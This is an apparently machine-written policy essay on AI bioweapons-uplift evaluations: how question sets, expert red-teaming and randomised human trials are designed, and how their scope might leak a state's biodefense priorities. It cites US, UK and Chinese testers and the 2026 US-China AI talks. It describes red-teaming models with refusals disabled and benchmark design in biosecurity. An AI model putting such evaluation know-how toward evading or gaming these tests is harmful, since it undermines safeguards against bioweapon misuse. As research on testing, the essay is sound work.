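# What a state's AI bioweapons-uplift tests reveal about its biodefense priorities

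## What are AI bioweapons-uplift tests, and why would a rival study their design?

An AI bioweapons-uplift test evaluates whether an AI model would help someone make or use a biological weapon. Governments and AI companies run these tests on their most capable systems, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents, often before release. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from the model compared with other tools, such as an internet search. A chatbot that only repeats what is in a library textbook provides almost no uplift, however alarming the text looks. The uplift may be large if the chatbot can help a beginner work out why an experiment keeps failing, even if no single answer contains secret information.

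Test designers have to choose what to cover, because there are many biological agents, an attack has several stages, and attackers range from lone amateurs to state laboratories. In a government programme, officials may choose with advice from agencies that specialise in biological threats. A foreign government that sees what they chose might treat it as a guide to what the testing state fears, and even to where its defences are weak. It is far from clear how good a guide it would be, because designers also choose for practical reasons, such as cost or the data they have.

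### How the tests work

The cheapest test is a question set. Specialists write questions about biology and laboratory work, sometimes hundreds of them, the model answers them, and graders compare its score with those of human experts. Testers can rerun the set inexpensively on every new model, which makes it useful for tracking trends. But it is a poor measure of uplift, because a high score shows that the model can produce correct answers, not that a person in a laboratory could act on them. If the questions circulate online, they can also end up in the training data of later models, and a good score may then reflect only memorised answers. Testers therefore have a reason to keep the questions private, apart from any danger in the text.

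In expert red-teaming, named after military exercises in which a team plays the enemy, biologists play the attacker. They question the model at length, often using a version whose developer has switched off its usual refusals, and then judge whether its answers would have helped a less skilled person overcome a real difficulty. Red-teamers can rephrase questions and change course, so they find weaknesses that a fixed list of questions misses. But the result depends on their judgement. A virologist with thirty years' experience may have forgotten what beginners find hard, and a second team might interpret the same transcript differently.

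Human trials come closest to measuring uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use only the internet, while the other can also use the model. Because it would be irresponsible to have volunteers work towards a weapon, the trial uses a harmless proxy task that needs similar skills. Uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates, p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the share of the model group that finishes the task and p₀ is the share of the internet-only group that does. Some testers report the ratio p₁/p₀ instead.

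A hypothetical example shows why such trials are hard to interpret. Suppose 8 of 40 volunteers finish the task with the internet alone (20%) and 14 of 40 finish with the model (35%). The second rate is 15 percentage points higher, or 1.75 times the first, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval on the difference runs from about −4 to +34 points, so the trial cannot rule out that the model made no difference. Halving the width of that interval takes about four times as many volunteers, all of whom need bench space and supervision if the task involves laboratory work. A tester who can run only one or two trials a year will therefore choose the task carefully, which is why an outsider would want to know which one was chosen.

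### The terms of biodefense

Biodefense is the work of preventing, detecting and treating deliberate outbreaks of disease. It starts from a threat assessment, which is a state's judgement of which biological threats are likely and how much harm they would do. Countermeasures are a state's defenses against a threat, such as vaccines, detectors and hospital response plans. A state has a countermeasure gap when it lacks an adequate countermeasure to a threat.

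A state's threat assessment and the gaps in its defenses are different secrets. A state may rank Agent A as its top threat yet have a large stockpile of good vaccine against it, and it may worry little about Agent B, despite having no defense against it, because its scientists think nobody could make it.

A test needs a threat model, which is narrower than an assessment and sets out who might attack, with what, by which steps and with what resources. The steps from intent to release form the attack pathway. The attacker's training and resources set the skill level, which ranges from novice to state programme. A designer might specify a small group with some university training and a modest budget, working with Agent A in the middle stages of the pathway. These choices determine much of the test's design, from the questions specialists write to the volunteers a trial recruits.

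### Scope, content and results

A finished test can reveal its scope, content or results, and different people would want each. The scope is the agents, attack steps and attacker skill level that the test covers. The content is the questions, reference answers and grading rules. The results are the scores.

A test's content is the most clearly dangerous part to publish, because a reliable answer key could teach an attacker the very things the testers worry about. A terrorist would want it more than a rival state with its own laboratories would. The results show whether a particular model helped with a kind of task, and they become outdated as newer models replace it.

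A test's scope gives a rival information about the state that designed it. A foreign analyst would take note of a line such as "Agents A and C, middle stages, novice attackers", but an official reviewing the document for dangerous technical detail might readily clear it because it teaches no biology. The line probably stays useful longer than a test score, because a state's view of biological threats changes more slowly than the range of available chatbots.

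The analyst would reason backwards from the test to the state's priorities. The test covers Agent A, so the threat model behind it includes Agent A. The state's threat assessment therefore probably ranks Agent A high, and perhaps the state has no good countermeasure to it. Each step is less certain than the one before. The threat model may come from a contractor or a public list rather than a secret assessment, and a state may rank an agent high even if it has plenty of vaccine. Still, even a weak clue might be useful to a rival. A rival with a weapons programme could use it in choosing an agent, and one without a programme could still ask what the other state knew about Agent A that its own scientists did not.

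### Who tests for states

In the United States, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, does this work. NIST records that in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the centre, originally the AI Safety Institute, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His department named biosecurity among the risks it would focus on, alongside cybersecurity and chemical weapons. The centre has apparently been renamed again since, to match President Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mandate includes voluntary agreements with developers and "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may pose risks to national security. If other agencies run secret tests, anyone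 trying to infer American priorities from the centre's work would see only part of what the government examines.

CAISI also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which its predecessor formed in November 2024. The task force brings together experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency, and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. By May 2026, NIST counted participants from more than ten agencies. At the launch, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, listed chemical and biological security among the task force's fields. TRAINS is the obvious place for a secret threat assessment to influence a test, because people from defence and intelligence bodies meet there with the people who build evaluations. NIST does not specify in its descriptions how often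 that happens.

Most of what the American government does publish is about its agreements with other organisations. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists memoranda of understanding with leading AI companies and the British institute. It also lists research or data agreements with outside groups, including the think tank RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Such agreements give CAISI access to private benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models) and let it share versions it has improved.

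Contracts also reveal some information about the tests. In October 2025, Signature Science (2025) announced that CAISI had selected it to develop benchmarks for the chemical and biological capabilities of advanced models, under an agreement with a ceiling of $3 million. A foreign analyst can learn from this that the United States pays for biological benchmarks, who builds some of them, and the maximum cost of this agreement, but not which agents, attack steps or types of attacker the benchmarks cover. Those details are presumably in the individual task orders and the benchmarks themselves.

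The tests will also change. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directs CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions to build and maintain national-security evaluations and to update them "as necessary". The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* quotes and commends this provision. Updating is good practice, but a rival who saw two editions of a test could compare them, and an agent that appears only in the newer edition may reveal more than any that was there from the start.

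Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests models for chemical and biological misuse, among other dangers, and in late 2024 it joined the American institute in testing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Its public reports summarize how models compare with human specialists on chemistry and biology questions, but it does not publish its own sensitive questions.

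Developers also run biological tests and publish findings in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. These cards often describe the type of attacker and the general nature of the task but withhold the questions, so companies may disclose more about the scope of their tests than governments do. When state testers work on a company's model under the voluntary agreements, the company may be able to infer from their queries what the state is testing for, unless the testers run the model on machines the company cannot monitor.

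### The US-China talks of 2026

Testing practices became part of American diplomacy with China in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from malicious non-state actors. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, a Reuters story, quoted him as saying that the United States would put in its own practices and "roll those out to the world". China's foreign ministry confirmed the planned dialogue the following week. TAG24's report on that announcement, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, cited analysts who counted AI-designed bioweapons among the worries Trump and Xi Jinping shared.

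In September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for twelve hours in Manhattan. After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, said that Bessent and He Lifeng had already held a first session and would hold the next before the end of November. Neither side gave much more detail, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

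Reports differ on whether biology is on the agenda for the US-China AI talks. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, which relays the Turkish agency Anadolu, paraphrases Bessent as wanting shared protocols for threats that include biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* quotes his CNBC remarks from the same day, in which he mentions uncontrollable agents, non-state actors and cyber attackers, but not biology. A week later, Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* repeated the biological item in almost the same terms, but the article was built around an Anadolu correspondent's question, so it is weak as independent confirmation. Bessent may well have named biology elsewhere that day. These reports support treating biology as a possible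 topic from the American side, but no Chinese official in them takes it up.

Trump sounded reluctant to share much. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him telling reporters after the summit, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Bessent nonetheless went further on 10 November. In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, he said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention biology. "Best practices" could mean how to choose a control group or how to stop test questions from leaking, and officials can discuss either without naming a biological agent. But a discussion of how to test for biological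 misuse can quickly lead to the question of which kinds of misuse to test for.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Bessent's public account the next day focused on an understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, he also discusses chips and trade, but the report does not mention testing practices. VOA added that no written statement released after the talks included even the military understanding. The public record of the Shenzhen meeting therefore gives no reason to think that either government has shown the other a biological test, or that they exchanged testing methods of any kind. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

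In an August letter to Bessent about unreleased models, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, offered a rule of thumb for bargaining over AI risks (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). If a policy is in America's interest even when America adopts it alone, Banks argued, it is worth asking China to reciprocate, because Chinese cheating would leave the United States no worse off. Testing fits this rule well, since the United States benefits from knowing what its own models can do, whatever China does with Chinese ones. The rule works badly for disclosing the list of what a test covers, because China would keep what it had learned even if it gave nothing back. The harm from sharing the list therefore depends on how much it reveals.

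## What does each choice in a test's design appear to say?

Besides agents, attack steps and attacker skill, a test's designers choose what to compare the model with, what score counts as alarming, and what to leave out. A reader could infer from each of these choices what the testing state fears, but each also has at least one more mundane explanation.

Tests by companies, institutes and contractors are better for practicing this kind of inference than governments' own tests, because their designers often explain their choices. An analyst can infer priorities from a test's scope as though a state had set it, then check the inference against the designers' stated aims.

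### The class of agent

If a state tested AI models only for help with bacterial weapons, a rival might conclude that the state's officials rank these above viruses and toxins, or that its hospitals are less prepared for a bacterial attack. The Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework, a method for building sets of biological test questions, covers only bacteria so far. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* that they are starting with bacteria "as a pilot" and present the work as a proof of concept. They work for two private firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, so no state made this choice.

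It is less certain who paid for the framework. The Frontier Model Forum, the association through which large AI developers cooperate on safety, lists it among its projects in a post titled *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. That is good evidence of an industry grant, but weaker evidence that the industry had a say in picking bacteria. The same post lists a set of 322 questions on laboratory work with viruses, built by the non-profit SecureBio. Someone who found only the bacterial set would think the developers feared bacteria, but the two sets together look like a division of labour.

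Official thinking may have had some influence on the test through the ten specialists who helped the firms outline an attack. Ackerman and colleagues' partial list of the specialists' current and former employers includes the White House science office, the National Intelligence Council and the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction. But the specialists were commenting on an outline that the firms had drafted, for a project about bacteria, and advice on how an attack unfolds is very different from a ranking of threats.

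Designers also have to decide whether to name dangerous agents. Many use harmless relatives as stand-ins, because a question about a dangerous organism may be an information hazard (a risk from spreading true information). *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) argues against this. Less laboratory guidance is public for tightly controlled organisms than for their harmless relatives, while more may be public about their history as weapons, so a model's performance on a stand-in may be a poor guide to how it would do on the real agent. A rival who saw real agents in a state's test might conclude that the state secretly worries about those agents, when the designers only wanted an accurate measurement.

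The firms' solution is a question set in three formats: one with bacteria already named, one with the organisms left blank, and one with both the organisms and the places left blank. A government that adopted a blank version would reveal a great deal about its priorities through the names its staff typed in, but almost nothing by using the framework itself. In their own trial run, the firms used the prefilled set and also filled the blanks at random from three bacteria they considered among the most dangerous. The selection therefore reflected the contractors' judgement and partly chance.

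A test's labels can reveal what it covers even when its questions stay secret. *BioTIER* (2026) describes a set of prompts for checking whether models refuse dangerous biological requests. Each prompt has tags for the broad class of agent (virus, bacterium, toxin, prion or general), the attacker's presumed skill level, and whether it concerns a "select agent", meaning one on the American government's published list of pathogens and toxins under special controls. Anyone who obtained the tags could count the prompts in each class without reading them. But if the counts followed the select-agent list, the analyst would learn only what that list already makes public.

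### The attacker's skill

A test of novices suggests that a state fears lone attackers, while one that assumes a team of trained microbiologists suggests that it worries about well-funded groups or other governments. But a state may also choose novices because they are much easier to recruit and their progress is easier to measure. An expert may complete a task so reliably without help that a model has no room to improve the result.

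There are also substantive reasons to test low-skilled attackers. Ackerman and colleagues give three: low-skilled people are more likely than skilled ones to attempt an attack, they have more to gain from a model's help, and they can still do substantial harm. A government in any country could accept all three, so a rival would learn little about that government's circumstances from its choice to test novices.

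The definition of "novice" also varies. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Zhang (2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI developers' safety policies. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The Emirati company G42 describes a person with only introductory biology, and Amazon describes someone who is not a subject-matter expert, which covers nearly everyone. Some of the policies describe no attacker. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an assessment of 18 models by the Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Lab, defines a novice as someone with less than undergraduate knowledge of biology and only basic facilities at home. Two governments could both announce that they test novices while one recruits science graduates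 and the other recruits people with no laboratory experience.

Zhang would replace such labels with six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Five of them have five levels and equipment has four, which allows 12,500 different profiles. An actor can be strong in some attributes and weak in others. A small extremist cell, for example, might have little money and poor equipment but know a good deal of biology and be willing to work for months. If a test specifies only "novice", it sets one attribute and whoever runs it chooses the rest.

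Those unstated assumptions can change the result. If one laboratory gives participants a day and another gives them a month, the two are testing different attackers even if both call their participants novices. Zhang cites RAND's finding that small differences in participants' expertise or resources can have large and unexpected effects on performance. He proposes that testers commit to a full attacker profile before they see any scores, much as medical researchers file plans before a trial. That would make results easier to compare. It would also produce a one-page statement of the attacker each tester had in mind, which would be very useful to a foreign analyst.

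Test designers often choose the attacker's skill level and the agent together. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by Zhang, has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. The threshold for known weapons covers individuals or small groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, while the one for novel weapons covers "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and attackers with more money and staff. If a government drew the same line, an analyst might infer that its stockpiles cover known agents and that it worries about new ones, particularly from another state's laboratories.

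Anthropic is a company deciding which safeguards its models need, and it has no stockpile. A new weapon demands more expertise than a known one, so any designer who separates the two will probably imagine a stronger attacker for the new one. An analyst who treats the agent and the attacker in the two thresholds as separate clues is therefore counting one clue twice. The mention of states also has a plain explanation. As models improve, testers have to consider stronger attackers, because those are the next ones a model might help. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

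### A trial of novices, read as a government's

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised laboratory trial in which 153 novices worked either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. In the model group 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, or roughly four people against five if the groups were about equal in size. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes the tasks as modelled on parts of a workflow with viruses and notes that the model group made modestly better progress on intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues estimated after the trial that the model group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet group's, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped a good deal or hindered slightly.

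Suppose a government had designed this trial alone and a rival had learned only its scope. The choice of participants would suggest that the government fears amateurs. The choice of tasks would suggest that it considers viruses a major threat and believes amateurs fail because they lack practical laboratory skill. A bolder analyst might argue that a state relying on amateurs to fail has little else to rely on, and therefore has a gap in its countermeasures.

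The choice of participants is almost no evidence of a state's biodefense priorities. A trial of this size needs well over a hundred people willing to work in a laboratory, and most testers could find that many only among beginners. Testers who have read earlier studies would also naturally choose laboratory work, since nearly all of those studies stopped at a written plan or a set of answers.

The choice of viruses is harder to explain by convenience. Beginners can learn basic techniques at least as easily with harmless bacteria, so a designer who cared only about cost could have used those instead. A rival would therefore be right to pay more attention to the tasks than to the participants. Even so, researchers with no access to secrets could also have had good reason to choose viruses. SecureBio's virus questions were already a standard measure of AI models, and a trial on related tasks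 lets researchers check whether high scores on such questions translate into success in a laboratory.

Completion rates were also low, and when only about one person in seventeen finishes, a trial can detect only a very large effect on completion. A rival might think that the government had set a hard task to get a reassuring answer, or that it had expected more people to finish, but couldn't tell which from the test's scope.

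### The stage of the attack

Testers seldom cover every stage of the attack pathway equally. If one stage gets the most questions, a rival may assume the state thinks attackers get stuck there, or that its police and customs officers are least likely to catch them there.

A count of questions can be misleading. In their bacterial framework, Ackerman and colleagues divide an attack into nine categories, from the decision to use a biological weapon to the avoidance of detection, with 117 tasks and 1,361 usable questions in all. Obtaining the agent has the most questions (279), followed by producing it (268), and together they account for 40% of the total. These totals don't establish that the designers worry most about supply, because obtaining the agent also has the most tasks. By questions per task, it ranks fifth, with about 12, while choosing an agent ranks first, with about 17.

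Neither ranking measures fear very well. The firms asked their specialists to begin with the parts of an attack they knew best, so a category may have many tasks because the firms had an expert in it. They then gave each task to at least three question-writers, or to five if the specialists thought AI might help with it extensively. Later they removed questions that applied to terrorism in general. This probably removed many questions from the category on avoiding detection, which has 13 tasks but only 95 questions. The firms kept the removed questions in reserve for other sets of tests, so an analyst who had only the biological set would not know they existed.

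Test results can lead testers to change which stage they test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compiles results across several generations of models, reports that models now score close to the maximum on written questions about the earliest stage, where an attacker is forming ideas. The paper therefore excludes those questions as a main indicator of risk. Measured uplift across the whole pathway remains low, and it has gone up and down between generations. If a government dropped the early stage from its next test, it would more likely be because new models all score near the maximum on it than because the government had stopped worrying about that stage.

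Computer work is also much cheaper to test than bench work, and the two can produce very different results. Chan and colleagues compare the trial of 153 novices with another 2026 study, in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biological tasks. Both studies assumed a similar level of skill, so the kind of task probably explains much of the difference in their findings. A ministry could therefore choose computer tasks to get alarming figures or bench tasks to get reassuring ones, but it could also choose computer tasks simply because they are cheaper.

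Designers of automated tests state such constraints openly. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which sets AI agents biological tasks, lists seven principles for similar benchmarks, including that testers should be able to run many assessments quickly, that tasks should limit information hazards and that results should come with precise human scores for comparison. A task that needs weeks of laboratory work is too slow to meet the first of these, however serious the threat it represents. The list also recommends basing threat models on past attempts at bioterrorism, so two countries that followed it would test for similar threats because they had drawn on the same cases.

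### The comparison tool

The tool a state compares its models with suggests what officials think attackers already have. If that tool is an internet search, a rival may conclude that officials expect attackers to have no AI of their own. A comparison with another AI model suggests that officials think attackers already have that model.

This example of a test that compares two AI models comes from a company. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a trial in which 20 people played novice attackers and wrote plans for work on a virus, with help from either the firm's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Reflection chose Kimi K3 because it wanted to know how much risk releasing Beam would add to a world in which Kimi K3 is already available. That purpose requires a strong model that anyone can get, and several of the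 strongest are Chinese. If an American agency had chosen Kimi K3, Beijing might have taken the trial as an accusation, or as a sign that Washington thinks Chinese models are the main source of danger.

Reflection found no statistically significant difference between the two models and concluded that neither gives novices material help. This kind of comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, because two models that both helped a great deal could also show no difference. With 20 participants, one of them a significant outlier, the trial also could not have settled the narrower question of which model helped more.

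Human experts are another common yardstick. Testers often use expert scores simply because the people who wrote the questions published them, which saves the cost of a new comparison group. A state that measures models against its own virologists might therefore seem to regard scarce expertise as its main protection when it may only have used the scores available. Chan and colleagues report that the best model scored 43.8% on SecureBio's questions, while virologists answering within their own specialities averaged 22.1%. The trial of novices, in which models made no clear difference, used a different yardstick and measured something different, so the two results need not conflict.

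### The pass mark

A state has to decide what test score is high enough to require action. A low threshold might suggest that the state has weak defences and can't tolerate even a little more risk, while a high one might suggest that it has plenty of vaccine or is in a hurry to release its models.

The bacterial framework has two thresholds for a worrying answer. In the trial run that Ackerman and colleagues describe, experts scored a model's answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and danger to the public. A "risk averse" user counts scores of 6 or more as worrying, while a "risk tolerant" user counts only scores of 8 or more. On the strictest way of combining the three scores, 10% of the answers reached the lower threshold and 1% reached the higher one. The firms' report card gives both results an A, so an outsider who saw only the grades would miss the difference.

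The rule for counting answers matters as much as the threshold. The firms also counted answers that were either dangerous or both accurate and complete, and 47.6% of answers passed the lower threshold under that looser rule. A government could report almost half of the answers as worrying, or one in a hundred, from the same scores. A rival that learned which rule the government had chosen would most naturally infer something about its attitude to risk. That attitude might come from a gap in countermeasures, but it might equally come from a cautious minister or a recent scandal.

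*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) applies several pass marks to red-team tests in four weapon domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. One mark requires experts to rate at least 10% of the material as expert-level, and another requires at least 70% of the red teams to have one or more qualifying conversations with the model. All four domains passed both marks, with between 19% and 69% on the first and at least 96% on the second. But only the radiological domain met both of the criteria set in advance for further review, and the paper reports no material uplift in biology. A state with these results would seem to have found biological danger if it published only the result on the 10% mark, but not if it published the results on the review criteria.

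Shanghai AI Lab based its warning line for troubleshooting laboratory protocols on human experts' test scores. The line is a "safety score" of 41.3%, where the score is the average share of questions a model gets wrong and a lower score means more danger. To set it, the lab took two published question sets on which human experts scored 38.4% and 79.0%, and averaged their error rates of 61.6% and 21.0%. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much help an attacker would need or how prepared China is. The lab cautions that its lines are only a preliminary reference and that setting informative ones would need in-depth threat modelling.

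### What is left out

Omissions are the most tempting clues to interpret and perhaps the easiest to misread. If a test leaves out an agent or technique, a rival may conclude that the state considers it harmless, has a good defence against it, or has never thought of it. A rival with a weapons programme would be most interested in the last possibility.

Shanghai AI Lab names three capabilities that it did not test: AI that carries out biological research by itself, chatbots connected to specialised biological software, and general-purpose models trained on biological data. It attributes the omissions to "methodological constraints", chiefly a lack of standard benchmarks, and calls the three capabilities critical areas for future assessment because they could give attackers a different order of help. The testers therefore left out some things that worried them. If China's health ministry had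 issued the same report, a foreign analyst might have misread the omissions as a sign that Beijing was worrying about chatbots and neglecting advanced AI.

RAND has tested part of what the Shanghai team left out. Its researchers evaluated whether seven leading AI agents could pick suitable biological software for a given task, since tools that once needed a specialist might become usable by people without training. Both institutions thought the subject important, but only RAND had a way to measure it. A reader who treated the two reports as national documents would wrongly conclude that the United States was worried about the subject and China had overlooked it.

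Much of the Shanghai design came from abroad. Shanghai AI Lab took its four classes of attacker and its list of worrying capabilities from a 2024 study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It based its six attack stages partly on the Frontier Model Forum's work and ran the tests with software from Britain's AI Security Institute. The lab did make some choices of its own, such as prioritizing biology over chemistry, partly because of cost and ease of concealment. But the threat perceptions in the report are mostly the British think tank's, which limits what an analyst can learn from it about Chinese ones. The team also lists as a limitation its lack of access to SecureBio's virus questions, a gap that reflects who shares data with whom.

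Test designers may also drop a question because its answer is easy to find online. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the firms gathered more than 7,000 candidate questions and cut them to 1,010. Besides removing duplicates, they discarded questions that could not reveal uplift, which in practice means those a person could easily answer with an ordinary search. The more thoroughly open sources cover a subject, the fewer questions about it remain. A rival therefore can't safely infer from thin coverage that the designers saw no danger in a subject, because the information might be dangerous but so easy to find that a chatbot adds nothing.

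Some attackers are missing because testing a model is the wrong way to assess the threat they pose. Chan and colleagues single out insiders, who can get around verification and monitoring at work. The four classes in Shanghai AI Lab's report do not include them. Insiders are dangerous mainly because of their access, and a question set measures what a model knows. A government that leaves insiders out of its uplift tests may be relying on the people who vet laboratory staff to guard against them.

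Finally, an outsider may mistake an unpublished item for an untested one. Ackerman and colleagues publish their nine categories but restrict the full list of 117 tasks to vetted users, because the tasks listed in sequence could serve as a blueprint for an attack. Most government testers would do the same, and many would also withhold the names of agents. If a state's published test summary omits Agent D, a rival cannot tell whether the designers left it out of the test or a reviewer removed it from the summary.

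## How do states decide what to study in biodefense, and how much of that is public?

A rival who infers a state's fears from its uplift tests assumes that the state's threat assessment shapes what it tests. That assumption is hard to check for AI tests because governments say little about how they choose the scope. Laboratory research on biological threats is better documented. In the United States, auditors and scientific reviewers have described how officials choose what to study. Their accounts show how closely the research follows the threat assessment and how much of the officials' reasoning is public.

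### From a risk assessment to a laboratory study

The fullest account is *Biodefense*, an October 2017 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The process it describes starts with the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment (BTRA), a computer model that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses to compare the dangers of different biological agents. A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments to guide biodefense spending, and DHS produced editions in 2006, 2008, 2010 and 2017.

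The model multiplies an attack's likelihood by its expected consequences. For example, an attack with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year and an expected toll of 2,000 deaths would contribute 0.2 expected deaths a year. An agent's total risk is the sum of these figures for all attacks involving it. The 2017 edition included 37 agents and more than 600,000 scenarios with predicted effects on health or the economy. DHS calculated the consequences of each scenario 10,000 times to allow for variability in the results.

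Some of this apparent precision rests on opinion. Laboratory data can show how an agent behaves, but people have to estimate how likely a terrorist group is to choose it. For the 2017 edition, DHS had survey responses from 15 specialists who took part voluntarily. They specialized mainly in terrorism, and some came from intelligence agencies.

The BTRA also covers only attacks by non-state groups. The Defense Intelligence Agency reports separately on other countries' biological programmes. A foreign government that obtained the whole BTRA would still not know how much the United States feared an attack by that government.

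DHS officials next search the BTRA for knowledge gaps, meaning missing or doubtful figures. They give priority to those that are very uncertain and have a large effect on the estimated consequences. They identified 22 priority gaps from the 2010 edition and planned to close them within six to ten years. The research takes place at the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), a high-security federal laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

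The laboratory can't study all the gaps at once, so each year's plan also depends on money, staff and equipment. Planners prefer questions that experiments can answer clearly, ideally within three or four years, and choose some work to maintain the laboratory's technical skills. A DHS group then checks the plan against the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Officials told GAO that this check encourages narrow, short projects. The 2016 plan had seven studies and a budget of about $8 million. The results go back into the BTRA. Research since the 2010 edition had changed 62 of its data points on eight agents.

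The risk assessment shapes the research, but an outsider who saw only the projects could easily misread why they were chosen. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, DHS directed the laboratory to study how the disease spreads and how well common disinfectants work. A foreign analyst who knew only the topic might have inferred that officials had a new fear of Ebola as a weapon, when they were responding to a natural outbreak. The FBI's criminal cases can also change what the laboratory studies. Officials also try to cover a variety of bacteria, viruses and toxins, so a single toxin study may reflect that aim more than any particular worry about toxins.

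### Dangerous and poorly understood

By 2017 DHS had a software tool, the Research Prioritization Matrix, that scored knowledge gaps. Each score covers one property of one agent. GAO describes the formula only in outline. The formula uses the BTRA's estimates of likelihood and consequence, a sensitivity analysis (a check of how much the result changes when one input changes), and the analysts' confidence in the underlying data. Officials expected the tool to have more influence on the 2018 research plan than it had before.

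A simplified version shows what such a rule selects. Let R be the agent's risk, S the sensitivity of the result to the property in question, and C the confidence in the data, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is then

R × S × (1 − C).

Suppose Agent A has a risk of 0.9 and scientists already know the property well, so C is 0.9. Agent B has a lower risk, 0.6, but the data are poor, so C is 0.3. If S is 0.5 for both, A scores 0.045 and B scores 0.21. The laboratory would study B first, even though A is more dangerous.

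The rule favours topics that are dangerous and poorly understood, which are not necessarily the threats the state has no defence against. The state might have no vaccine against agent A and a large stockpile of countermeasures against agent B, and still study B because nobody has good data on it. A rival who took the research on B as a sign of a countermeasure gap would wrongly conclude that the state was less prepared for B than for A.

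Defences do affect the score indirectly. The BTRA includes a model of how well the public health system could limit illness and death with the medical countermeasures available, so a good new vaccine would lower an agent's risk. If it halved B's risk to 0.3, B's score would fall to 0.105, which is still more than twice A's. But an outsider could not separate the effect of defences on the score from the effects of likelihood and uncertainty.

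If designers of uplift tests used a similar rule, they would focus on dangerous tasks where they did not yet know how much a model would help. Once they were sure that models helped a great deal with a task, they might stop testing it and work on safeguards instead.

### The criticisms of 2008

The first edition of the BTRA drew heavy criticism. In August 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, convened a committee to review it. In *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a technical chapter of its 2008 report, the committee objected to how DHS had presented its results.

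DHS had multiplied each agent's probability of use by the deaths expected if someone used it, and then divided by the total for all 28 agents in that edition. Agent i's share of the risk was therefore

pᵢcᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼcⱼ,

where p is the probability of use and c the expected deaths. If three agents had expected tolls of 10, 30 and 60 deaths a year, their shares would be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the true tolls were a thousand times smaller, the shares would be exactly the same. DHS left the total out of its report, so the committee could not work back to the actual numbers.

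The committee wrote that this step "damages the results irreparably" for risk management and other decisions. It suspected that DHS had meant well and wanted to soften some stark figures. An official could see from the shares which agent to worry about most, but not whether any agent deserved money that might otherwise go to influenza or road safety. Likewise, a rival who obtained the ranking could not tell how alarmed the government was.

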